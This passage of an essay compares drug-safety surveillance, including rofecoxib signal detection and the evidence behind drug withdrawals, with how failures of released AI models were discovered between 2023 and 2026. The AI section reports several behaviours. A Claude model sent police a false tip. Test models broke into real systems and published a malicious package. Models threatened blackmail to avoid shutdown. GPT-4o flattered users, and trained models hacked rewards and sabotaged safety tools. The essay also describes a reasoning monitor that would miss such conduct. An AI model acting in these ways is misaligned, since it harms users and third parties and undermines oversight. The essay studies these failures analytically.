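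How blocking COX-2 leads to a heart attack is less certain. Many accounts, including those by Mukherjee and by Karha and Topol, describe the drugs as upsetting a balance between prostacyclin and thromboxane. Grosser and colleagues consider this too simple, because prostacyclin restrains platelets whatever stimulates them, not only when thromboxane does.

Sceptics also argued that blood vessels have other defences against clots, such as nitric oxide, which could make up for the loss of prostacyclin. Experiments in mice suggest that these defences are not enough. Mice without the prostacyclin receptor do not form clots spontaneously, but they clot more than normal mice when researchers injure or irritate a vessel. Mice with one working copy of the receptor gene fall in between, so even a partial loss increases clotting. This is relevant to people because the drugs cut their urinary products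 of prostacyclin by only about half.

The timing of the harm fits the hypothesis fairly well. If the drugs make platelets react more strongly to a trigger, patients who are close to forming a clot should be harmed first. Harm appeared within days or weeks after bypass surgery, within months in VIGOR's arthritis patients and more slowly in people with polyps. Grosser and colleagues suggest that in low-risk patients the loss of prostacyclin also speeds up the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries, a slower process. However, they worked out much of this after seeing the results, and a theory that allows for both fast and slow harm is hard to refute.

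Rofecoxib may also have raised the risk of clots by raising blood pressure. In APPROVe, systolic pressure rose by an average of 3.4 mm Hg on rofecoxib and fell by 0.5 on placebo. When the investigators adjusted for blood pressure, the relative risk of a clot fell only from 1.92 to 1.87, so pressure seems to explain little of the increase. Low-dose aspirin reduces thromboxane, so it should lessen the danger, but APPROVe showed no clear sign of this. Only about one patient in six was taking aspirin at the start, too few for a good test.

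The most serious objection concerns step 1. Later experiments with human cells and with mice lacking one or other COX gene suggest that blood vessels make most of their prostacyclin with COX-1, not COX-2. On this view, the original studies measured the substances in the volunteers' urine accurately, but FitzGerald's group was wrong to think they reflected how much prostacyclin was in the blood. FitzGerald and his colleagues reply that COX-2 is present in the lining of human blood vessels and that researchers can miss it if they prepare samples too late. They concede that nobody can be certain which tissue a substance in urine came from.

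Scientists have not settled this question. If the critics are right, the researchers correctly predicted heart attacks from a partly mistaken explanation, much as McBride identified thalidomide through a misleading comparison with a cancer drug. The prediction would still have been worth testing, because a trial of heart risk would have measured that risk whichever tissue the prostacyclin came from.

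El-Malah and colleagues report that celecoxib remains on sale with a prominent warning about heart risk, while Pfizer withdrew valdecoxib in 2005. If the prostacyclin account is right, some older painkillers may also raise heart risk. Diclofenac, which Grosser and colleagues describe as the most widely used traditional NSAID in the world, is about as selective for COX-2 as celecoxib is. A large trial compared celecoxib with diclofenac and ibuprofen and found similar rates of cardiovascular events in all the groups. The trial had no placebo group, so this could mean that celecoxib was safe or that diclofenac was just as dangerous.

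## Health-record surveillance and the overall record of withdrawals, 2005 to 2026

For the five years that Vioxx (rofecoxib) was on sale, doctors and insurers recorded patients' prescriptions and heart attacks. No single doctor had enough patients to notice the excess heart attacks, but a search across thousands of practices might have found them. After Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, several research groups searched such records to see how soon the excess could have been detected.

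### Two ways to search patient records

The most recent of these studies, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, appeared in March 2026 and uses the records of British general practitioners. It covers adults who were prescribed rofecoxib at least once between May 1999 and September 2004. Of these, 3,218 later had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. The researchers looked for a link with the drug in two ways.

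One was a nested case-control study, which compares people who fell ill (cases) with people from the same group who did not (controls). For each case, the researchers chose up to four other rofecoxib users of the same age and sex at the same practice, 10,745 in all. They then checked who had been taking the drug when the case fell ill. A prescription in the previous three months counted as current use, and one more than six months old as past use. If the drug causes heart attacks, current users should be more common among the cases. The cases included 1,350 current and 1,533 past users, and the controls 4,025 and 5,532, so the odds ratio was

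(1,350/1,533) ÷ (4,025/5,532) = 1.21

The figure was 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.29) after the researchers adjusted for the matching and for differences such as smoking and diabetes. Everyone in the comparison had at some point had a complaint for which a doctor chose rofecoxib, which makes the groups more alike. But the cases were still in worse health. About 43% had a history of cardiovascular disease, compared with 29% of the controls. Researchers can adjust only for differences that doctors recorded.

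A case-crossover study avoids this difficulty by comparing each patient with the same patient at an earlier time. The researchers compared the three months before each illness with up to four earlier three-month periods, with a gap of at least three months in between. A patient's sex, genes and long-standing diseases are the same in every period, so they cannot explain a difference. The design suits a drug that people take on and off and an illness that begins suddenly. Patients were taking rofecoxib in 41.9% of the periods just before an illness and 29.1% of the earlier ones, for a ratio of 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18).

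The researchers repeated both analyses using only the data that would have existed one, two, three, four and five years after the British launch. The case-crossover study first showed a significant excess at two years, with a ratio of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25). The case-control estimate was already 1.48 at two years but became significant only at three years, when it was 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81).

The figure of 3.94 is probably too high, since the APPROVe trial found that rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk. Case-crossover studies exaggerate the danger of any drug whose use is growing. Suppose 10% of a group take a new drug in the earlier periods and 30% in the later one, simply because more doctors have started prescribing it. Even if the drug is harmless, the ratio will be

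(0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = 3.9

Use of rofecoxib did grow quickly. American pharmacies dispensed 4.8 million prescriptions in 1999, when it was on sale for about seven months, and 20.6 million in 2000, according to *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007). The 2026 study acknowledges this bias, and it would explain why the study's ratio was much lower over the whole period, during which use levelled off and then fell.

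They also cite a Danish study that corrected for the bias with a case-time-control design. This design measures how much use of the drug rose among people who did not fall ill, and divides the ratio for people who did fall ill by the ratio for those who did not. The study still found a signal after a year and a half, so rising prescriptions probably don't fully explain the early warning in the British data.

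### How much time a search would have saved

The two-year mark after the British launch fell in May 2001, about six months after the VIGOR trial was published. The 2026 study concludes that records could have revealed the harm considerably sooner than trials run after approval, which is true of APPROVe but not of VIGOR.

May 2001 was more than three years before the withdrawal, but *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* estimates that new records take six months to a year to reach researchers. A realistic date for the signal is therefore between late 2001 and the spring of 2002. Pharmacies dispensed 55.7 million of the 106.6 million American prescriptions for rofecoxib in 2002 or later. If regulators had acted on the signal at once, they could have prevented about half of the drug's use in the United States.

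The signal might also have helped settle whether VIGOR showed harm from rofecoxib or protection from naproxen, because patient records include people who were taking neither. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) reports a nested case-control study among 1.4 million Californians who received an NSAID through their health plan between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. The table compares people taking each drug with people who had last taken an NSAID more than 60 days earlier.

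| Drug being taken | Cases | Controls | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib, up to 25 mg a day | 58 | 188 | 1.23 (0.89 to 1.71) |
| Rofecoxib, more than 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.00 (1.09 to 8.31) |
| Naproxen | 367 | 1,409 | 1.14 (1.00 to 1.30) |
| Celecoxib | 126 | 491 | 0.84 (0.67 to 1.04) |

Naproxen users had slightly more heart attacks than people taking nothing, which is strong evidence against the theory that naproxen explained VIGOR's result. The evidence about rofecoxib itself was weaker, because the high-dose figure depended on 18 people and the result for ordinary doses could have been due to chance.

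In the study's main result, rofecoxib users had 1.59 times the risk of celecoxib users. That ratio may be too high, because celecoxib looks almost protective in these records, but a later placebo-controlled trial found that it more than doubled the risk. The two results may both be right, since the trial used 400 or 800 mg a day, more than most arthritis patients take. But the records may instead have made celecoxib look safer than it was.

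Graham and his co-authors estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States by applying the relative risks from the two trials, 5 for high doses and 2 for standard ones. VIGOR's fivefold figure may partly reflect a benefit from naproxen, and the ratios from their own health-record data would give about a third as many cases. Their data ended in December 2001, but the FDA did not post a preliminary version of their study until November 2004, a month after the withdrawal.

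### Records compared with spontaneous reports

The 2018 comparison of the two sources used health records covering 30 million people in four European countries and the WHO's worldwide collection of spontaneous reports. The health records showed a strong signal for heart attack in the third quarter of 2000, with rofecoxib users at 4.5 times the risk of non-users. The spontaneous reports showed none until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib, 93% described events that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it. Doctors and patients evidently began to blame the drug only after hearing it was dangerous.

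The difference was probably less than four years. The search of the reports used three narrow terms, such as "acute myocardial infarction", and left out plain "myocardial infarction", so it may have missed earlier reports. The health-record analysis did not correct for other differences between users and non-users that affect their risk. It found 49 heart attacks in about 5,600 patient-years during 2000, or 0.9% a year. If that was 4.5 times the rate in non-users, the non-users' rate was about 0.2% a year, well below the 0.52% that Mukherjee took from the placebo groups of older aspirin trials. The users were probably at higher risk to begin with. By 2003 the ratio had settled at around 2, which agrees with APPROVe.

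Brownstein and colleagues tried a simpler method that ignored prescriptions. They tracked monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals and calculated that the running total would have set off an alarm in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale, when admissions were 9% above normal. Admissions stayed high for most of the next few years and returned to normal within about a month of the drug's withdrawal.

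Rofecoxib can hardly have caused all of the rise, although the fit is striking. In late 1999, American prescriptions for rofecoxib and celecoxib together were enough for about 1% of the population. If those people had four times the average risk of a heart attack and the drugs doubled that risk, admissions would have risen by about 4%. The researchers had also set the alarm to go off by mistake once every 50 months on average, which gives it about a 23% chance of a false alarm in the 13 months to January 2000. This kind of alarm also does not identify a cause, so a hospital that noticed the increase in 2000 would have had no more reason to suspect a painkiller than a hard winter.

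### Sentinel and the problem of false alarms

All these researchers knew which drug and which illness to look at. A regulator watching thousands of drugs does not. In 2008 the FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative to build a national system for active surveillance. A pilot began in 2009, and the full system followed in 2016, according to Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*. (*Application of implementation science framework to develop and adopt regulatory science* dates the start of the changeover to September 2014.)

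The insurers and health systems in Sentinel keep their own data but convert it to a common format, so that the same analysis can run at every site. By 2016 the system covered 178 million people. It has relied mainly on insurance claims, which list diagnoses and prescriptions but leave out much clinical detail. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes work to add fuller medical records. The FDA has separate systems for medical devices and for biological products such as vaccines, as *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* explains.

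The FDA designed Sentinel to investigate signals found elsewhere, and only later began using it to look for new ones. Norén and colleagues, who include staff of the American, European and British regulators, report three such searches. These covered semaglutide (for diabetes and obesity), erenumab (for migraine) and a version of filgrastim (which raises white blood cell counts). The patterns matched what doctors already knew about the drugs, and none of the alerts was a new signal. This is mildly reassuring about the method but does not show that it can find unknown harms.

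A pilot within IMI PROTECT, a European research project, produced around 500 statistical alerts from British general practice records. Reviewers dismissed more than 400 of them at the first check and examined a few of the rest in depth. They found delayed diagnoses and prescriptions that patients should not have received, but no new adverse reactions. Another European project found that a network of health records gave more false alarms than a database of spontaneous reports.

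Some false alarms are unavoidable in a wide search. Suppose a system checks 10,000 combinations of drug and illness, of which 20 are real reactions. It has enough data to detect each real reaction 80% of the time, and it wrongly flags 2.5% of the other combinations, as a standard significance test would. It will then raise about 16 true alarms and 250 false ones. If the regulator tightens the test so that only 1 in 10,000 harmless combinations is flagged, the system will raise only about one false alarm, but it will detect only three or four of the 20 reactions. It would need more than two and a half times as much data to detect 16 again.

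A regulator running such a search would have found rofecoxib (Vioxx) near the top of a short list of strong signals. The confidence intervals in the 2026 study imply that chance would produce a result as strong as the two-year case-crossover signal one to two times in 10,000 tests, and one as strong as the three-year case-control signal two to three times.

Larger databases do not remove bias. If a new drug's use is rising, or doctors give it to sicker patients, more data will make the misleading ratio precise enough to pass even a strict test. Evidence of a mechanism can help by narrowing the search. By 1999, studies of volunteers' urine had suggested that COX-2 inhibitors might promote clots, so a regulator could have checked two drugs for one group of illnesses instead of searching all drugs and illnesses. A signal from that check would have been much easier to believe.

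Searches of health records have worked best as a follow-up to reports of possible harm. Spontaneous reports suggested that some women taking anticoagulants were having severe uterine bleeding. The FDA confirmed this in health records, which also showed that the risk differed between the drugs, and the finding led to new prescribing information. Reports from Israel and the United States gave the first signal that mRNA COVID-19 vaccines could inflame the heart in young men. Analysts had already planned searches of several American databases, and these supported the link and quickly showed how common the problem was.

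A review cited by Norén and colleagues covered more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9% of them, or about 70, rested on epidemiological data, and in most of those cases the data served to check a signal from another source. Sentinel was fully running for only the last few years of that period, but the three later searches do not show a larger role for such data. Health records also show only what a doctor has diagnosed. Most people with valve damage from fen-phen had no symptoms and no heart scan, so the damage would not have appeared in a claims database.

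### What 462 withdrawals rested on

Igho Onakpoya and two colleagues at Oxford studied what evidence regulators and companies had when they withdrew drugs. They searched regulators' websites, WHO lists, textbooks and journals. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, published in 2016, covers withdrawals in any country, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, the researchers used a standard ranking to record the strongest evidence available before the year of its first withdrawal.

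| Strongest evidence before withdrawal | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 6 | 1% |
| Randomised trial | 27 | 6% |
| Non-randomised study with a comparison group or follow-up | 43 | 9% |
| Case reports | 330 | 71% |
| Mechanism-based reasoning | 56 | 12% |

Of the 56 drugs in the last row, 49 were withdrawn because of animal studies. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal overall, at 18%, and deaths contributed to a quarter of withdrawals.

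Case reports have become less dominant. They were the best evidence for 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s and 60% of those launched in the 1990s. (The paper prints 64% for the 1990s, but its own figures are 27 of 45.) For launches from 2000 to 2008 the share was 35%, but with only 9 of 26 drugs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 54%. This group is also incomplete, because the count stops in 2013 and withdrawn drugs launched after 1960 typically stayed on the market for ten years. Still, a shift towards controlled evidence is likely, since companies and regulators now run many more studies after approval.

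The median delay between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. First reports have tended to appear sooner for newer drugs, but the delay from report to withdrawal has not consistently shortened. Regulators disagreed, and 39% of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) describes the case of metamizole, a painkiller first linked to a death in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with changes to the label.

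Some of these delays look longer than they were. The team's separate study of diet drugs, *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), dates the first report against fenfluramine to 1981, 16 years before its withdrawal. But that report was about high blood pressure in the lungs, and the drug was withdrawn because it damaged heart valves. Doctors first published the valve damage in 1997, and the manufacturers withdrew the drug within weeks. A long delay can also be reasonable when the first report is weak. Most of the first reports that Venning examined were correct, but later evidence had confirmed only 7 of the 19 that were not convincing on their own.

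### Newer counts

A more recent list, *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026), counts 166 drugs removed from the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 and manufacturers discontinued 88, often because of poor sales. Removals peaked in the 2000s. The list sorts drugs by their use and adverse reactions, so it cannot show whether withdrawals have continued to rely less on case reports. It is also not always reliable about who removed a drug. It puts rofecoxib among the drugs the FDA banned, although Merck withdrew it voluntarily.

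Safety notices from Peru and Chile provide better evidence about recent practice. Pérez-Salazar, Yataco-Camarena and Rodríguez-Tanta (2026), in *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products*, examined 153 notices from 2014 to 2023. Almost all were based on FDA warnings, so they mostly reflect the evidence American regulators used. In each country, about 40% of the notices relied on spontaneous reports alone. Including notices that combined such reports with trials or observational studies, the share was 81% in Peru and 91% in Chile. Only two notices, both Chilean, relied on laboratory or animal work. Most notices led to a label change or advice to doctors, which requires less proof than a withdrawal, so these figures do not contradict the fall to 35%.

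### What the counts leave out

The 71% figure is the share of harms for which case reports were the best evidence available when the drug was withdrawn, not the share that doctors discovered. A study of 19 European withdrawals between 2002 and 2011, which Onakpoya and colleagues cite, counted every kind of evidence used and not only the strongest. Case reports contributed to 18 of the decisions and randomised trials to 12. Recording only the strongest evidence would have made case reports seem far less important.

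The ranking disadvantages mechanism most, because mechanism comes last. A prediction counts only if no patient data of any kind had appeared by the time of the withdrawal. If someone publishes a case report or runs a trial to test the prediction, the report or trial gets the credit. The Oxford team's coding of four familiar drugs shows this effect.

| Drug | What first gave reason to suspect the harm | Evidence recorded |
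|---|---|---|
| Fenfluramine | A sonographer saw leaking valves in two patients | Non-randomised studies |
| Dexfenfluramine | The same observation, since it is a form of fenfluramine | Case reports |
| Benfluorex | The body turns it into the compound that made fenfluramine harmful | Non-randomised studies |
| Rofecoxib | Its effect on prostacyclin suggested a risk of clots | Randomised trials |

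Mechanism gave the earliest grounds for suspicion in two of the four cases, but neither case is credited to it. The coding is also somewhat arbitrary. Manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine on the same day because of the same surveys, yet they are in different categories.

A bigger problem is that the counts omit every drug that a prediction kept off the market, such as a compound that a company abandoned because it blocks the hERG channel or deforms rabbit fetuses. In the diet-drug study, Onakpoya and colleagues found 47 discontinued products but excluded 11 herbal ones and 11 that companies had dropped before approval, leaving 25. If companies dropped all 11 because of predicted harm, prediction stopped almost a third of the 36 conventional drugs that failed.

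A rough calculation suggests how large the omission could be across all drugs. At the success rates the FDA gives for each phase of testing, about 14 drugs fail in human trials for every one that gets through. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn, or about 1 in 24. Combining these figures gives around 340 trial failures for each withdrawal. If companies dropped even 1% of those failed drugs because of a harm they had inferred from biology or animals, they would have dropped more than three for every drug withdrawn on any kind of evidence. The calculation leaves out compounds that companies reject before human trials, when they run most of their safety screens.

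The number of abandoned drugs overstates the number of correct predictions, however, because some of those drugs would have been safe, as verapamil is despite blocking hERG. Nobody finds out which ones, because nobody takes them. When a drug is withdrawn, researchers can at least check the suspicion against the records of patients who took it.

The counts also omit harms that nobody has noticed. Rofecoxib would probably have stayed on sale longer if Merck had not happened to test it against bowel polyps in a three-year trial with a placebo group. Detecting a 20% increase in heart attack risk, rather than a doubling, would have taken a trial more than 15 times as large, and doctors would have had even less reason to report the harm. A drug with that smaller risk could be on sale today, undetected. Trials and record studies are therefore credited with a small share of withdrawals partly because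 people have seldom run one large enough to detect such harms.

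## How failures of released AI models have been found, 2023 to 2026

To build a language model, developers train a network to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then train it further on example answers and on scores for its own responses. Before release, they test the model on sets of questions, have experts try it, and sometimes give it to a small share of users.

Some failures still appear only after release. As with the drugs, it helps to ask separately who first noticed each failure, what proved it, when anyone explained it and how the developer responded.

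### Complaints from users

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited conversations to five questions. The company could act quickly because it could cap their length without knowing why long conversations went wrong. It might have acted sooner, since a user in India had complained about the chatbot's rudeness on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, during an earlier trial.

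OpenAI has given a much fuller account of an April 2025 failure. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. In one exchange, retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

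The results of OpenAI's tests before release had been mostly favourable. The model did well on standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

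A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI judged the trial by measures such as how often users clicked thumbs up, and people tend to approve of flattery. With ten times as many users, the company would have measured more precisely how much they liked the new model, but it still would not have measured whether the model was good for them.

OpenAI released and withdrew the update within about five days. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

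On 2 May OpenAI offered a provisional explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had rated highly. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Restoring the old version was good evidence that the update had caused the problem, but it could not show which change was responsible.

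### Real faults among the usual complaints

Users' complaints are less useful when people complain all the time. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, reported that its answers had got worse. Willison (2025), a programmer, notes that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but these were correct. A faulty update to the software that runs the models had made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. Willison also quotes Anthropic on a separate bug that affected two other models between 26 August and 5 September.

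In a review that September, Anthropic traced another bug back to 5 August. It affected fewer than 1% of requests to one model at first, and the company took about a month to fix it. Anthropic's own tests had not detected the decline that users were describing. User reports gave only a weak signal because the bug initially affected few people and the background rate of complaints was high.

These bugs were in the software and hardware that deliver the models' answers. Once engineers found them, they could fully explain them, which is rarely possible when a model learns bad behaviour in training.

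### The false police tip

Some failures affect nobody in a position to complain. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model thought up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit it from submitting forms.

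One of the pages described a murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, but the page contained no such description.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. That was 72 days after the event. Anthropic notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

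Even a detective who had read the tip would probably have taken it for a person's mistake or hoax. Only Anthropic had the records that could identify the sender.

Anthropic made the case public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the actions into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

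Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This fits the case involving data behind a fee well, but it doesn't obviously fit the police tip, because the instructions allowed the model to submit forms and choose another task. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the police and company accounts, concludes that neither establishes why the model wrote the tip. Anthropic nevertheless acted on all the cases. It is changing its training, and it turned off live internet access for every internal evaluation until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

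### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

Anthropic had found more serious failures in its records that summer. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

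Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test. It disclosed the incidents on 30 July. That scan had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so the first pass selected about 1.3 million transcripts for every run in an incident.

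Having complete records therefore did not lead to quick discovery. The January incident sat in the company's files for about seven months.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that account in September, when it published an alignment assessment, an investigation of whether the models had behaved as their developers intended. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from various points. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model without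 the earlier transcript, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the evidence as a sign of a real system.

Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The company could not find a single root cause in the training. Measurements of the models' internal activity supported the new account only weakly, so most of the evidence for it comes from experiments on behaviour.

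These incidents happened in tests, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, and the company thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the argument that nothing was real.

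### Blackmail in an experiment

Developers can also find a failure by setting up a situation that might provoke it. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a fictional company where they could learn from e-mails that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Bölling reports in *Anthropic finds answer* that Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 96% of tests. Anthropic had first seen such behaviour before releasing the model.

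Anthropic took about another year to offer an explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's belief that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), a machine-generated summary, the company had also reported in April 2026 that emotion-like internal states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced blackmail and cheating in high-pressure simulations. The two explanations are compatible, because such states could trigger behaviour that the model learned from internet text.

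Anthropic says that its newer models no longer behave this way. This is hard to assess, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Willison quotes the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (a safety report published with a new model), in which Anthropic chose not to report full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model wrote so often that it was being tested that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. The same model later sent the false tip to the police, though nothing in those scenarios resembled a web form.

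Fixing a model's behaviour in one scenario does not ensure that it behaves well in related ones. A follow-up on the Anthropic Alignment Science blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but describes other failures found by experiment, in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them.

### Emergent misalignment

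*Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025 by a group including Jan Betley and Owain Evans, describes a failure the group found by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans when asked open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against human interests, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

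The researchers used control models to identify the cause. A model trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same insecure code after the researchers had rewritten the requests to say that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore could not have caused the misbehavior. The original and rewritten examples differed in whether the assistant appeared to be deceiving the user. Another version misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the question, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have passed it as safe.

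OpenAI researchers published an explanation in June 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. Several features were more active after the bad training than before it. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responded to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Directly strengthening this feature made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

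This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the behaviour. It also suggests that the damage spreads because training on bad code strengthens a general pattern for a bad character, and that character also gives bad medical advice. Training the model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the effect.

Later work has not completed the explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment varies across test questions. The internal changes that training produced on the training prompts had moderate to high overlap with those on the test questions, which fits the idea of a shared pattern. They also looked for a way to do the same narrow training that would leave the model better behaved in general, but changing the learning schedule did not clearly achieve this.

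Emergent misalignment is a practical concern even though no developer deliberately trains a product to write insecure code, because a model can learn to cheat without anyone intending it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model learned reward hacking, or getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. It then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does, because the researchers had given the model information about how to cheat.

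### When interpretability came first

In the cases so far, people saw bad behaviour and then looked for its cause. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and can sometimes let people find the cause before they see the behaviour.

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying how language models represent tokens, the words and word fragments into which they divide text. They found that some tokens, including several Reddit usernames, had unusual internal representations. When they asked OpenAI's models to repeat these tokens, the models evaded the request, produced a different word or responded with an insult. This was probably because the usernames were common in the text used to choose the tokens but rare in the text used to train the models, so the models learned almost nothing about them. By mid-February, OpenAI had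 changed ChatGPT so that it handled the tokens normally.

A behavioural test could have found this fault, because anyone could have asked the models to repeat each of the about 50,000 tokens in their vocabulary. Nobody had a reason to run that test until the internal representations looked strange.

Anthropic reported a subtler example in March 2025. Asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer and said it had carried the one, the method taught in school. It had actually used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. Nobody had planted this mismatch either, and a tester who saw only the answer and the explanation would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. The mismatch did no harm in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with models' accounts of their own reasoning. Anthropic relied too heavily on such accounts in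 its July 2026 report on the hacking incidents.

Most known examples of more dangerous problems come from experiments in which researchers planted them. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, one team trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four other teams had three days to discover the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

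That comparison is weaker evidence for interpretability than it seems, because the successful teams also had the training data, and searching it was a powerful method in its own right. The researchers also got information about the goal through behavioural tricks, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation. A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (2026), contained 56 models with planted behaviours that they did not disclose when asked directly. An AI investigator used various tools to look for these behaviours. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that sent the model many different prompts and examined its replies.

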